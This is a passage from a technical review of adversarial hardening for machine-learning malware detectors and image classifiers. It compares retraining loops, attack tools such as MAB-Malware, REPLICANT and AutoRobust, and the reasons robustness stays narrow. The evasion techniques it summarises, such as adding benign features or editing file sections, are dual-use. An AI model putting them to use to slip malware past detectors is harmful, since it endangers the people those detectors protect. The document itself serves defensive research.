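### Repeating the attack and the retraining

A defender can play the part of the adaptive attacker in advance, by attacking each new version of the detector and retraining it on the result. The procedure is a loop:

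1. Train a detector on unmodified programs.
2. Attack it, and keep the modified malware that evades it.
3. Add these samples to the training data, labelled as malicious, and retrain.
4. Attack the retrained detector, starting again from the original malware.
5. Return to step 3 until the attack finds nothing new or a set number of rounds has passed.

A defender who retrains only once stops after step 3 and never learns whether the attack can find another way around the new detector. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*. They trained a separate random forest for each of three families of Windows malware, using 250 malicious and 250 benign programs per family. They attacked these detectors with MAB-Malware, which changes a file's sections, headers and added data. It tries modifications, learns which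 ones tend to work, and then removes the unnecessary ones.

| | Mokes | Strab | DCRat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack success, no hardening | 95.8% | 77.4% | 96.0% |
| Attack success, retrained once | 6.3% | 45.3% | 90.0% |
| Attack success, after the loop | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| New evasive samples in each round | 130, 139, 5, 4 | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 | 155, 155, 155 |
| Accuracy on unmodified programs, before and after | 100%, 100% | 90%, 98% | 98%, 100% |

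For DCRat, retraining once was almost useless. The attack found a full batch of 155 evasive samples three times in a row, then found none. A defender who gave up after two rounds would have seen no progress. For Strab, a defender might have concluded too early that retraining had worked, because the number of new evasive samples fell to 25 in the third round before rising to 99.

Jurečková and colleagues ran MAB-Malware again on the final detectors, using test programs that had played no part in the training, so the attack could adjust its choices to the finished model. But the tool and its modifications were the same as in training. The researchers write that the loop "exhausts" the attacker's search space and reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy alone. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that this tool stopped succeeding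 within its budget.

The tests were also small. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 48 malicious programs for Mokes, 53 for Strab and 50 for DCRat. An attack that fails on all 50 programs could still have a true success rate as high as 6%. Jurečková and colleagues report that the average number of queries for a successful attack on Strab rose from 31 to 3,118. But a 1.9% success rate on 53 programs is one success, so the second figure comes from a single program.

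The loop did not reduce clean accuracy, and for two families accuracy improved. This is encouraging, but each detector only had to tell one malware family from benign software, which is easier than recognising malware in general. Each test included only about 50 benign programs, so a single false alarm gives a false-alarm rate of about 2%, and the experiment can't show whether the detectors would meet a limit of 0.1%. The benign test programs were also unmodified. A detector that had only learned to recognise traces of MAB-Malware would do well in this test, but might raise false alarms on benign files that other tools have altered in similar ways.

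In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to a dynamic detector, which reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, including the files it opened, the registry keys it changed and the commands it ran. A well-known commercial antivirus product uses this type of model. The data were reports on 8,600 benign programs and 17,600 malicious ones from three families.

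The attacker in this loop, called AutoRobust, learns by trial and error. At each step it chooses the type of change, the part of the report to change, and the new content. It uses an explanation tool to find the entries that matter most for the detector's verdict. It may add entries anywhere and replace most existing ones, but it may not remove any or rename the system functions a program calls, because either change could break the malware. When it renames a file, it changes the name everywhere in the report, as if the program had used the new name.

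The changes are made to the reports rather than the programs, because running every modified program for 150 seconds would have made one training session last about seven years. Editing the reports took 45 hours on average. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that this favours the defender, since an attacker has to build a working program, while a defender only needs a report that such a program could produce.

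Within several rounds, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. The paper turns such a figure into a guarantee by treating the attack as a game in which the attacker earns 1 for evading the detector within a fixed number of steps and 0 otherwise. The attacker's average reward is then the share of malware that evades the detector. If the best possible attack policy averages 1 − p, the detector withstands every attack of this kind on a share p of the programs.

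The statement is true almost by definition, but it assumes the best possible attack policy. A learning algorithm may settle on a worse one, whose failures make the detector look more robust than it is. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also warn against measuring robustness on samples held back from the training loop, because the same policy generated them and they resemble the training samples. They recommend training a new attacker from scratch against the finished detector, on programs kept out of training, with enough time to converge. A success rate that falls to zero inside the loop shows only that the loop's own attacker can no longer evade the detector. How much unmodified malware the detector still catches must be measured separately.

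Even a new attacker of this kind chooses from the same list of modifications as the old one. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that training should cover all the changes an attacker can make in practice, and perhaps only those, because training on others can weaken a model. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the defender has listed those changes.

McFadden and colleagues took their 15-round design from this work, but attacks on their detectors still had a mean success rate of 9.9% at the end. This may be because the two Windows studies used only one to three malware families per detector, whereas the Android detectors faced many kinds of malware. The attacker's budget also matters. Their side experiment showed that a loop that seems to have stopped yielding new samples may yield them again once the attacker has longer to learn, so the 0% figures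 for Mokes, DCRat and AutoRobust might not hold against an attacker with more time.

Cortellazzi and colleagues also tested hardening in a later version of the study by Pierazzi and colleagues. According to Bostani and colleagues, they found that training on working apps made detectors more robust to realistic attacks, while training on impossible feature vectors harmed detection on unmodified apps. Bostani and colleagues found that both effects depend on the model. On Drebin features, their neural network had an F1 score of 88.9 before hardening and between 89.0 and 89.7 after hardening with PGD, JSMA or PK-Greedy samples. A linear model fell from 86.1 to 72.6 with PGD but only to 85.1 with PK-Greedy. So a defender with a linear model has a strong reason to generate realistic samples in every round of hardening, at about a second each, while a defender with a neural network may not need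 to.

### Updating a hardened detector

The detector stops changing when a loop ends, but malware and benign software don't, which makes evasion easier even for an attacker who learns nothing new. In tests by McFadden and colleagues on ordinary detectors, REPLICANT succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the year of the target's training data, 78.7% from the following year, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. The detectors had caught all of this malware before the attack, so they still recognised the newer samples, but less reliably once attacked.

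The usual remedy is active learning. Each month, the defender has experts label the new apps the detector is least certain about, then retrains the detector on them. McFadden and colleagues used 400 apps a month and followed several versions of their detectors for three years. They also tested their own variant, robust active learning, which runs one round of REPLICANT on the malware collected in each period and adds the evasive samples to the retraining data. The table shows averages over the three years. The white-box attacker could see the detector's confidence scores, while the black-box attacker could see only its verdicts.

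| Detector | F1 score | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No hardening, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning only | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening only | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardening, then robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates made the hardened detectors much better at recognising new malware but raised the attack success rate from almost nothing to about 20%, even though the attack method had not changed. The defender had retrained the detectors on apps that included no attack samples, so nothing in the updates preserved the robustness gained from hardening. Adding new attack samples each month avoided nearly all of this loss and lowered F1 by less than one point compared with ordinary active learning.

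The low success rates are less reassuring given the F1 scores in the second column. Hardening lowered the score in the first month and slightly raised the average over three years, but that average is still very poor at 29.5. An attacker with a new program may not need to modify it to get past such a detector.

The last two columns have a more serious limitation, which is that both attackers used fixed policies from the original training period. They could try several versions of an app, but they did not learn from the changes in the detector over three years, while robust active learning trained the detector against new REPLICANT policies every month.

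In this test, fixed policies succeeded 0.1% of the time against hardened detectors. REPLICANT had earlier succeeded 9.9% of the time against detectors hardened in the same way, when it could learn against them. The two tests cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the figures below 1% are a poor guide to how often an adaptive attacker would succeed. The 20% figure after ordinary updates is probably an underestimate too. To check, McFadden and colleagues would have had to train a new attacker against each updated detector, with gadgets from newer apps to reflect capability drift.

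### Errors in measuring robustness

Some studies overstate robustness even against attackers who don't adapt, because they test a detector only on the attacks it trained on. Rullo criticises EXE-scanner, a detector by Kozák and colleagues, for this. EXE-scanner trains only on modified malware and checks the files that an existing detector has passed as harmless. The existing detector stays unchanged, so hardening can't stop it from detecting malware it already recognises. Adding EXE-scanner raised detection from 91% to over 97%, but the same attacks generated the training and test samples, so the gain may not extend to other attacks. Rullo's own test of Phantomware avoids this error, since Phantomware doesn't train on attack samples, but it makes the other error of replaying old files.

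Ignoring a detector's robustness before hardening can mislead just as badly. Li and colleagues trained the image-based detector AdvDA on PGD samples, and the best version stopped 89.8% of attacks by MalGuise, which it had not been trained on. But the detector had already stopped 87.1% before hardening. Bostani and colleagues propose measuring the gain as a share of the improvement that was still possible. PGD training achieved about 21% by this measure, and training on MalGuise itself, using only the newer programs, achieved about 60%.

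A detector can also appear more robust because it raises alarms more readily. When Rullo fine-tuned MalConv on samples from eleven attacks, the share of malware it missed fell about tenfold for most families. But false alarms also increased, exceeding 10% of benign programs for three families. Without a threshold reset like the one Lucas and colleagues used, it is unclear how much of the gain came from flagging more files.

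An attacker with less knowledge of a detector can be more successful than one with full knowledge. Bostani and colleagues found that, against neural networks hardened with PGD, EvadeDroid was more successful than PK-Greedy in most cases, although only PK-Greedy has full knowledge of the model. This contradicts the common assumption among researchers that an attacker with full knowledge is the worst case, and that a detector which survives this attacker is therefore safe from all others.

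Knowing the model can't hurt an attacker, who is free to ignore that knowledge, but an attacker who knows less can still do better with more effective modifications or a better search. "Full knowledge" refers only to what an attacker can see, not to what the attacker can do to a program. Bostani and colleagues therefore recommend testing with attackers at several levels of knowledge.

They also say it is an error to test detectors against unrealistic attacks, because this makes the detectors look weaker than they are. An attack can preserve a program's behaviour and still be unrealistic if the defender could easily remove its changes before the detector reads the file. One example is an Android app that requests a permission it never uses, and bytes appended to a Windows program may be another. A hardened detector that fails against such changes might be adequate in a product that strips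 them out first, provided the attacker cannot make them harder to remove.

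## Why does the robustness stay narrow?

Hardening usually works against the attack used in training, but what the detector learns about that attack often helps little against a different search method, another kind of modification or new gadgets. A small hypothetical detector shows one way this can happen.

### An invented detector with six features

The detector checks for two features that are common in malware, m₁ and m₂, and four that are common in benign programs, g₁ to g₄. Each has the value 1 if the program contains it and 0 if not. The detector flags a program when its score s exceeds 0:

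$$s=2m_1+m_2-2g_1-2g_2-2g_3-2g_4-0.5$$

A malicious program with both malware features and no benign ones scores 2.5. The attacker can add benign features without changing what the program does. Adding one lowers the score to 0.5, which still raises an alarm, but adding a second lowers it to −1.5 and the program goes undetected.

The defender now trains on an attack that always adds g₁ and g₂. To catch the modified malware, training sets both features' weights to 0. A benign program that contains both malware features as well as g₁ and g₃ used to score −1.5, but would now score 0.5 and raise a false alarm. Training can correct this by moving the weights of g₃ and g₄ from −2 to −3, which lowers that program's score to −0.5.

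| Features added to the malware | Score before hardening | Score after hardening |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| g₁ | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| g₁ and g₂ | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| g₃ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| g₁ and g₃ | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| g₃ and g₄ | −1.5 | −3.5 |

The hardened detector would catch everything in a test with the training attack. But an attacker can now evade it by adding only g₃, where two additions were needed before, and five of the six possible pairs of benign features still evade it.

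This mechanism is possible but has not been measured. The nearest measurement comes from Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, whose detector reads sandbox reports. They used an explanation tool to find the smallest part of a report that scores nearly the same as the whole, and counted the kinds of entry in these parts over 15 rounds of hardening. The detector at first relied heavily on the files a program used, then relied less on them and more on registry keys, system functions and executed commands. In a version that also told malware families apart, system functions became the most common kind of entry.

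System functions are also the only entries that the attacker in that study could not replace. As in the invented example, the detector's reliance shifted, but this time towards something harder to change. This is probably because the training attack could alter every part of the report, whereas the attack in the invented example never touched g₃ or g₄. The measurement is rough because the counts are shares of a total, so a fall in one category forces a rise elsewhere.

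The example suggests several reasons the robustness stays narrow. The training attack tried only one pair of features, the detector learned to recognize that attack, and the next attacker changed other features. The linear model could correct a mistake only by adjusting weights that also affected its other classifications.

### How much of the perturbation set training covers

In McFadden and colleagues' tests, varied training samples generally gave broader protection than greedy ones, although the attacks that produced them used the same gadgets. Bostani and colleagues tested coverage in other ways with Rubik, their framework for varying the data, features, model and training settings. They hardened neural networks with JSMA at 20 limits on the number of changed features. With the 10,000 Drebin features, 12 of the 20 networks achieved more than half of the possible improvement against PK-Greedy,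 compared with 17 of 20 with RAMDA's 379 features.

This fits the idea that a smaller space is easier to cover, but no training attack can try more than a tiny fraction of either space. There are about 10²⁴² ways to choose 100 features out of 10,000, and about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 100 out of 379. The detector has to generalize from the few combinations it sees in training, so its robustness depends on which ones the attack happens to produce.

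Bostani and colleagues raised the PGD limit from 100 changed features to as many as 800, and this made little difference or did harm. A higher limit enlarges the set of changes that training can search, but it adds far more combinations than the same number of training samples can represent, so the result doesn't refute the coverage explanation. Using more samples often helped neural networks, and the researchers suggest that it can make up for poor results at high limits.

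Training on samples that cause larger errors doesn't necessarily protect a detector against more attacks either. PGD samples cause larger errors than JSMA samples, so they come closer to the inner maximum in the training objective. Yet 120 of the 240 detectors hardened with JSMA resisted realistic attacks better than their PGD-trained counterparts.

Poor coverage of the perturbation set can't explain every failure. When McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker new gadgets, the resulting apps were outside that set, so a more thorough search of it during training would not have found them.

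### Signs of malice or traces of the tool

A detector might also pass a test by recognising traces of the attack tool. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite a study of packed programs which concluded that ordinary static detectors recognise packing rather than malice. Hardening can create a similar shortcut if the defender modifies only malware. Any mark the tool leaves then appears only in the malicious training examples, so the detector can learn to treat it as a sign of malice even if it has nothing to do with what the program does.

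AIMED may leave such a mark. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that AIMED changed 266 features in every sample and another 84 in more than half. Their random forest resisted AIMED much better after retraining on these samples, but it may have done so by learning the pattern that the changes leave behind. Applying AIMED's modifications to benign programs and counting the false alarms would test this, but the researchers modified only malware.

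Results from Lucas and colleagues count against the simplest version of this explanation, that the detector merely learned to flag the marks left by displacing code. Randomly displaced code contains the same jumps and the same kind of filler as code displaced by a guided attack. If that explanation were right, random samples should have been almost as useful for training as guided ones, but they were far less useful. The training programs eligible for modification also included 31,421 benign and 69,743 malicious ones, so displaced code was probably not a reliable sign of malice.

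The detector may instead have learned to discount optimised bytes, which only the guided attacks produce. These bytes are also a trace of the attack, but the results of Greedy training suggest that learning to discount them is useful, because several attacks produce them.

In many experiments, poor coverage and traces of the tool are hard to tell apart. A greedy attack that reuses a few gadgets covers little of the perturbation set, and its samples also share an obvious mark. The random forest that stopped APG but not REPLICANT could have failed for either reason.

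### Which features training and the attack change

Rubik includes a density plot that compares the features changed in training with those changed in a later attack. A feature's horizontal position is the number of samples in which the training attack changed it, and its vertical position is the number in which the test attack did. The test attack often changes features near the top left, where g₃ from the invented example would be, but the training attack rarely changed them.

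Bostani and colleagues use these plots to explain why training a RAMDA network on EvadeDroid also protected it against PK-Greedy. The plots show some overlap between the features that EvadeDroid changed in training and those that the attacks changed afterwards.

Bostani and colleagues also considered whether hardening works by making the detector's decisions smoother. They measured roughness by drawing random variants of a training sample, within the permitted number of changes, and estimating how often the detector's verdict on them differed from its verdict on the original. In one comparison, a decision tree's robustness fell from 58.1% to 18.8% while its roughness barely changed. They conclude that, with discrete features, robustness depends mainly on feature alignment (training changes the same features as the attack) and less on smoothness.

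The roughness measure may not settle this, because it averages over random variants, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose that adding any one of ten particular features, out of 10,000, makes malware pass as benign. A random variant with 50 changes includes at least one of the ten only about 5% of the time, so the detector looks smooth, but an attacker who knows the ten succeeds every time. A detector could therefore keep the same roughness while becoming much easier to evade.

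The plots show a correlation but don't establish its cause. The attack runs against the hardened detector, so training influences which features the attack changes. In the invented example, an attacker had no reason to prefer g₃ to g₁ before hardening. Afterwards only g₃ and g₄ work, so a plot would show no overlap between training and attack. Part of this mismatch would result from the hardening rather than explain why it failed. The training attacks also differ in how they search and how varied their samples are, and either difference could affect both the overlap and the robustness.

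A causal test would change which features training covers and keep everything else fixed. McFadden and colleagues came closest when they withheld half of the gadgets from training. REPLICANT became far more successful as it gained the missing half, although its search method stayed the same. This is better evidence that uncovered features matter than the plots are. But the attacker's list of gadgets also doubled, which gives any search more options. Limiting the attacker to the missing half would have provided a cleaner comparison.

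### Direction and distance

Training against one attack may not protect a detector from another that changes the same features in different ways. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared realistic attacks with attacks that take little computation but need not produce realistic samples. They studied Windows malware, text classification and the detection of botnets, which are networks of infected computers under an attacker's control. They trained models to resist each type of attack, then tested them against a realistic one.

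The study measured two properties of the samples, cosine similarity and "aggressiveness". Cosine similarity compares the direction of two changes, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Aggressiveness is how far an attack moves a sample, as a fraction of the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified sample of the class the attacker wants to imitate.

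The table shows these measures and the resulting robust accuracy. The low-compute attack is DeepWordBug for text and PGD for botnets and malware. The realistic attack is TextFooler for text, FENCE for botnets and AIMED for malware.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap and realistic | No hardening | Cheap samples | Realistic samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 and 0.84 | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
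| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 and 0.80 | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 and 0.49 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 and 0.09 | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 and 0.54 | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 and 42.26 | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

In botnet detection, training on PGD attacks gave complete protection against FENCE, an attack that keeps to the constraints of real network traffic. On the Neris data, PGD changed every feature it could, while FENCE made large changes to only two. But both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent through port 443.

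The malware result is hard to explain by looking only at which features change. PGD changed almost all of the 24,222 features, including those that AIMED uses, so a Rubik plot would show plenty of overlap, yet training on PGD's samples achieved almost nothing. PGD's changes pointed in a different direction from AIMED's and were tiny, moving a program only 2% of the distance to the nearest benign one. Counting changed features probably works better on Rubik's Android data, where every feature is 0 or 1 and adding a feature is always the same change.

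The published table gives AIMED, whose average is 42, a standard deviation of 0, and MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02, a standard deviation of 629. The two standard deviations look swapped. If they are, a few extreme programs may account for most of AIMED's average. PGD training might also have failed for a simpler reason. A random forest has no gradient for PGD to follow, so Dyrmishi and colleagues generated the samples with a separate neural network. The forest may already have classified many of them correctly, which would have left it little to learn.

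For text, by contrast, the unrealistic and realistic attacks moved samples in similar directions and by similar distances, but training on the unrealistic samples gave less than a third of the improvement. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to coverage. Samples from DeepWordBug, an unrealistic attack that changes letters within words, formed tight clusters, while samples from TextFooler, a realistic attack that substitutes synonyms, were more spread out. Their measure of spread adds up the distances between the samples and their centre, so it also rises with the number of samples. But training on four times as many DeepWordBug samples did not close the gap, so quantity alone doesn't explain it.

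### Whether a model can keep its earlier corrections

A linear model separates malicious from benign programs with a single flat boundary. Bostani and colleagues suggest that moving this boundary to catch new samples can undo an earlier correction, which they call forgetting. A neural network can bend its boundary to catch the new samples and keep the earlier correction. They present this as a diagram of how forgetting could work, not as an experimental result.

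In tests by McFadden and colleagues, APG training failed to protect a linear SVM, as one would expect if the model kept losing its corrections, but REPLICANT training protected it well. The SVM could evidently retain many corrections at once if the training data covered what needed correcting.

Forgetting in the strict sense is also an unlikely cause here, because the researchers added each round's samples to the existing training data and the model kept seeing the old ones. The cycle in the invented example may be a better explanation. If training reduces the influence of the gadgets that APG ranks highest, the next ones on the list take their place, and if there are thousands of gadgets, many could still be left after 15 rounds.

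More flexible models can forget too. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues saw temporary drops in accuracy on unmodified reports while hardening a neural network that classified malware by family. They attribute the drops partly to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what a model learned earlier. Changing the ratio of unmodified to modified reports made the problem much less prominent. McFadden and colleagues' hardened detectors, most of them nonlinear, also lost robustness when monthly updates contained no attack samples. How well a detector keeps its corrections therefore depends a good deal on the data the defender continues to train it on.

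The choice of model has a clearer effect on what hardening costs. These are the F1 scores that Bostani and colleagues measured on unmodified apps with RAMDA features:

| Model | No hardening | PGD samples | JSMA samples | PK-Greedy samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural network | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Decision tree | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Linear model | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |

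The linear model lost 17 to 20 points when trained on PGD and JSMA samples, but almost none when trained on PK-Greedy samples, which come from working apps. Bostani and colleagues suggest that impossible samples make the two classes overlap artificially, so the model adapts to regions where no real app can lie and classifies real apps less accurately. The neural network lost at most 1.5 points, presumably because it is more flexible.

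### When samples that are not working programs help

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic samples bring no improvement in small numbers, they never will. When they increased the number of such samples from 1,500 to 6,000, the random forest's robustness against AIMED stayed the same. Bostani and colleagues dispute this conclusion. On Drebin features, their JSMA-trained network resisted a wider range of attacks than networks trained on either realistic attack, and they found that adding more samples could meaningfully improve robustness.

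The two results can both be correct because the experiments differ. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained a random forest on samples they had prepared in advance, which barely differed from the originals. Bostani and colleagues generated samples during the network's training, and each change switched a whole feature on or off. A gadget also switches whole features on, so a JSMA sample can resemble a modified app in the detector's input even if nobody could build an app with exactly those features.

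Working directly on a neural network doesn't guarantee success, however. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also tried gradient-based training on their sandbox detector, without requiring the samples to match reports that a real program could produce. With up to 1,000 changes allowed per report, the attack's success rate fell only from 73.8% to 72.2%. With up to 2,000, it fell from 80.2% to 71.8%. Training on feasible changes lowered the two rates to 0% and 1.6%. Both methods left accuracy on unmodified reports at 99.1%, up from 99.0%. The infeasible samples wasted computing time but did not noticeably use up the model's capacity, unlike those that damaged the linear Android model.

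An impossible sample is probably useful only if it resembles a real attack's output and the detector initially misclassifies it. The GreedyBlock files of Lucas and colleagues meet the first condition. The PGD samples used against AIMED do not, and they may also have fooled the detector too rarely.

A defender can check this before doing much hardening, by comparing a few low-compute samples with samples from a realistic attack and counting how many of the low-compute ones fool the detector. Dyrmishi and colleagues propose going further and using captured attack samples to make low-compute attacks more realistic. Both approaches need examples of the attack in question, so a defender can't use either to find out whether low-compute samples resemble an attack that nobody has seen.

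## Do image classifiers show the same pattern?

Early work on adversarial training dealt mostly with image classifiers, and experiments on them are much quicker. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a fairly robust classifier for small images in six minutes, whereas a single pass through the training data took Lucas and colleagues between one and ten days. If image classifiers also fail on unfamiliar attacks, the narrow robustness of malware detectors probably comes more from adversarial training itself than from anything specific to programs.

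### Three effects that share a name

Image researchers use the word "overfitting" for two other effects, which are easy to confuse with failure on unfamiliar attacks.

Robust overfitting is a loss of robustness on new examples, even when the attack is the one used in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained classifiers against the PGD attack and tested them against the same attack on new pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, the error rate under attack fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% as training continued. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Meanwhile, the classifiers kept getting better at resisting attacks on their training pictures. The error rate on unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures also fell slightly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed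 the problem. Stopping training early was the best single remedy they found. It made plain PGD training perform about as well as TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better.

Catastrophic overfitting happens when the training attack is too weak. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes a picture in one large step, while PGD takes many small ones. When Wong and colleagues trained a classifier on FGSM samples, it correctly classified 85.18% of unmodified pictures and 0.00% of those modified by PGD, even though both attacks had the same limit on pixel changes. Starting each FGSM step from a random point near the picture raised accuracy on PGD-modified pictures to 44.01%.

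In an experiment in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy against PGD dropped sharply around the 13th pass through the data, while accuracy against FGSM jumped. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes this kind of collapse to the classifier learning to make its own gradient misleading. FGSM follows that gradient once and produces a picture that doesn't fool the classifier, but a better search still finds pictures that do.

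The malware studies mostly describe what Li and colleagues call robustness overfitting, in which a detector resists the attack used in training but not other attacks. The table shows how to tell the three apart.

| Effect | Attack that reveals it | Visible on the training examples? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust overfitting | The training attack itself | No | Stopping early |
| Catastrophic overfitting | A stronger search for the same kind of change | Yes | A better training attack |
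| Robustness overfitting | A different attack, often with other kinds of change | Probably, since training never included that attack | No simple remedy |

Some malware results resemble catastrophic overfitting. For example, Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained a Windows detector on dFGSM samples, and it failed almost completely against an attack that searched the same permitted additions differently. The parallel is loose because dFGSM takes many steps, while catastrophic overfitting typically occurs in training with single-step attacks.

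### Could malware detectors suffer from robust overfitting?

The data from Lucas and colleagues can't settle this. They stopped after one pass through the training data because training took so much computation and because robustness and ordinary detection were by then improving only slowly. The later GreedyBlock detectors trained for at most three passes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Rice and colleagues, robust overfitting began after about 100 passes, and in the earliest case they describe, on pictures of house numbers, it began after the ninth. At one to ten days per pass, 100 passes would have taken the original malware system between three months and almost three years.

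A detector that reads feature vectors would be much easier to test. After every training pass, researchers could run the training attack on held-out malware and check whether the attack's success rate had begun to rise. If it had, a defender could gain robustness just by stopping training sooner.

Robust overfitting wouldn't explain the failures against other attacks. The MalConv trained on Disp still resisted Disp on programs that weren't in its training data, but the Kreuk attack evaded it on 65% of those same programs.

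### From one kind of image change to another

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) contains an experiment much like the one on IPR, Disp and Kreuk. It used four attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures:

- The ℓ∞ attack changes any pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels.
- The ℓ2 attack limits the overall size of the change, so it can alter some pixels more than others.
- StAdv shifts pixels slightly to new positions, which bends the picture.
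- ReColorAdv changes the colours.

The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly, so higher is better. The "any attack" column counts a picture as correct only if the classifier withstood all four attacks on it.

| Trained on | Unmodified | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Any attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No modified pictures | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
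| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

As with malware, training on an attack protects best against that attack, and protection against other attacks ranges from good to none. Training on ℓ∞ samples protects against recolouring almost as well as training on recoloured images does, but the reverse isn't true. IPR and Disp showed the same asymmetry. The reason may be similar, since recolouring makes limited changes to many pixels at once and ℓ∞ samples already contain such changes.

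In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a larger test of 48 hardened classifiers against eight attacks, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. They reserved six of the attacks, including simulated fog and snow, elastic warping and changes to the compressed JPEG data, for measuring robustness to unforeseen attacks. They scored a classifier on each attack by its accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. A score of 100 means the classifier did roughly as well as if its designer had known the attack in advance.

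An ordinary classifier averaged 14.0 on the six reserved attacks, and the best classifier trained on ℓ2 samples averaged 50.7. So training on a single attack gave about half the protection that advance knowledge of the attacks would have given, which is better than many of the malware results. Adding ℓ∞ samples doubled the computation and raised the average only to 50.9.

Training against stronger ℓ∞ attacks eventually made classifiers less robust to the reserved attacks. When Kang and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ training limit from 4 to 32 brightness levels, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average on the reserved attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Accuracy on unmodified pictures also fell, from 83.9% to 70.8%, which may account for part of the lower average. A defender who tested only against ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the classifier trained at a limit of 16, which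 had the highest ℓ∞ score (89.1) but averaged only 37.5 on the reserved attacks.

### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that sometimes no classifier can resist two types of attack at once. In those cases better training samples can't help, contrary to what most explanations for narrow robustness in malware detectors assume.

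Their proof uses an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals the label most of the time. The other d features are weak, and each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that leans only slightly towards the label, by

$$\eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

where α is a constant. With 10,000 weak features and α = 2, each leans by just 0.02, but their sum still has the correct sign about 98% of the time.

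Suppose the true label is +1. An ℓ∞ attacker who can move every feature by 0.04 shifts the mean of each weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, which gives their sum the wrong sign about 98% of the time. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.96. An ℓ1 attacker whose changes can total 2 across all features can move the strong feature from 1 to −1. Changing the weak features by the same total would hardly matter, because their sum averages 200.

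A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists ℓ∞ attacks and fails against ℓ1 attacks, and one that uses the weak features does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier for this task averages at least 50% error across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations. They note that real data are much more complex, so the proof shows that a conflict is possible but not how common it is.

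On real pictures the conflict was mild. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained only on ℓ∞ samples withstood 71.0% of ℓ∞ attacks but only 16.4% of ℓ1 attacks. A classifier trained on whichever of the two attacks did more damage to each picture withstood both on 61.1% of pictures. Judging by the classifiers trained on one attack each, the best possible result was 66.2%. The conflict therefore lowered robustness by about five percentage points, whereas leaving ℓ1 attacks out of training had lowered it by about 45.

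A better search for attacks during training recovers some of the robustness that joint training loses. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduces a training attack that selects among ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 moves at every step, much as PAD later did for Android features. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained this way withstood all three attacks on 47.0% of images. Running the attacks separately and training on the worst result gave 34.9%, training on all the results gave 40.6%, and training on ℓ∞ alone gave 15.6%.

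The comparison also depends on happening to choose good settings. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, classifiers trained on the worst of three separate attacks exceeded 40% accuracy under attack in only about a tenth of the configurations tried. Many of the classifiers seemed more robust than they were until they were tested with an attack that doesn't use gradients. Tramèr and Boneh trace this to filters in the network that ignore any pixel value below a threshold. On MNIST's mostly black images, these filters block small ℓ∞ changes. They also leave gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks with no gradient to follow, although a large enough change to a few pixels can still fool the classifier.

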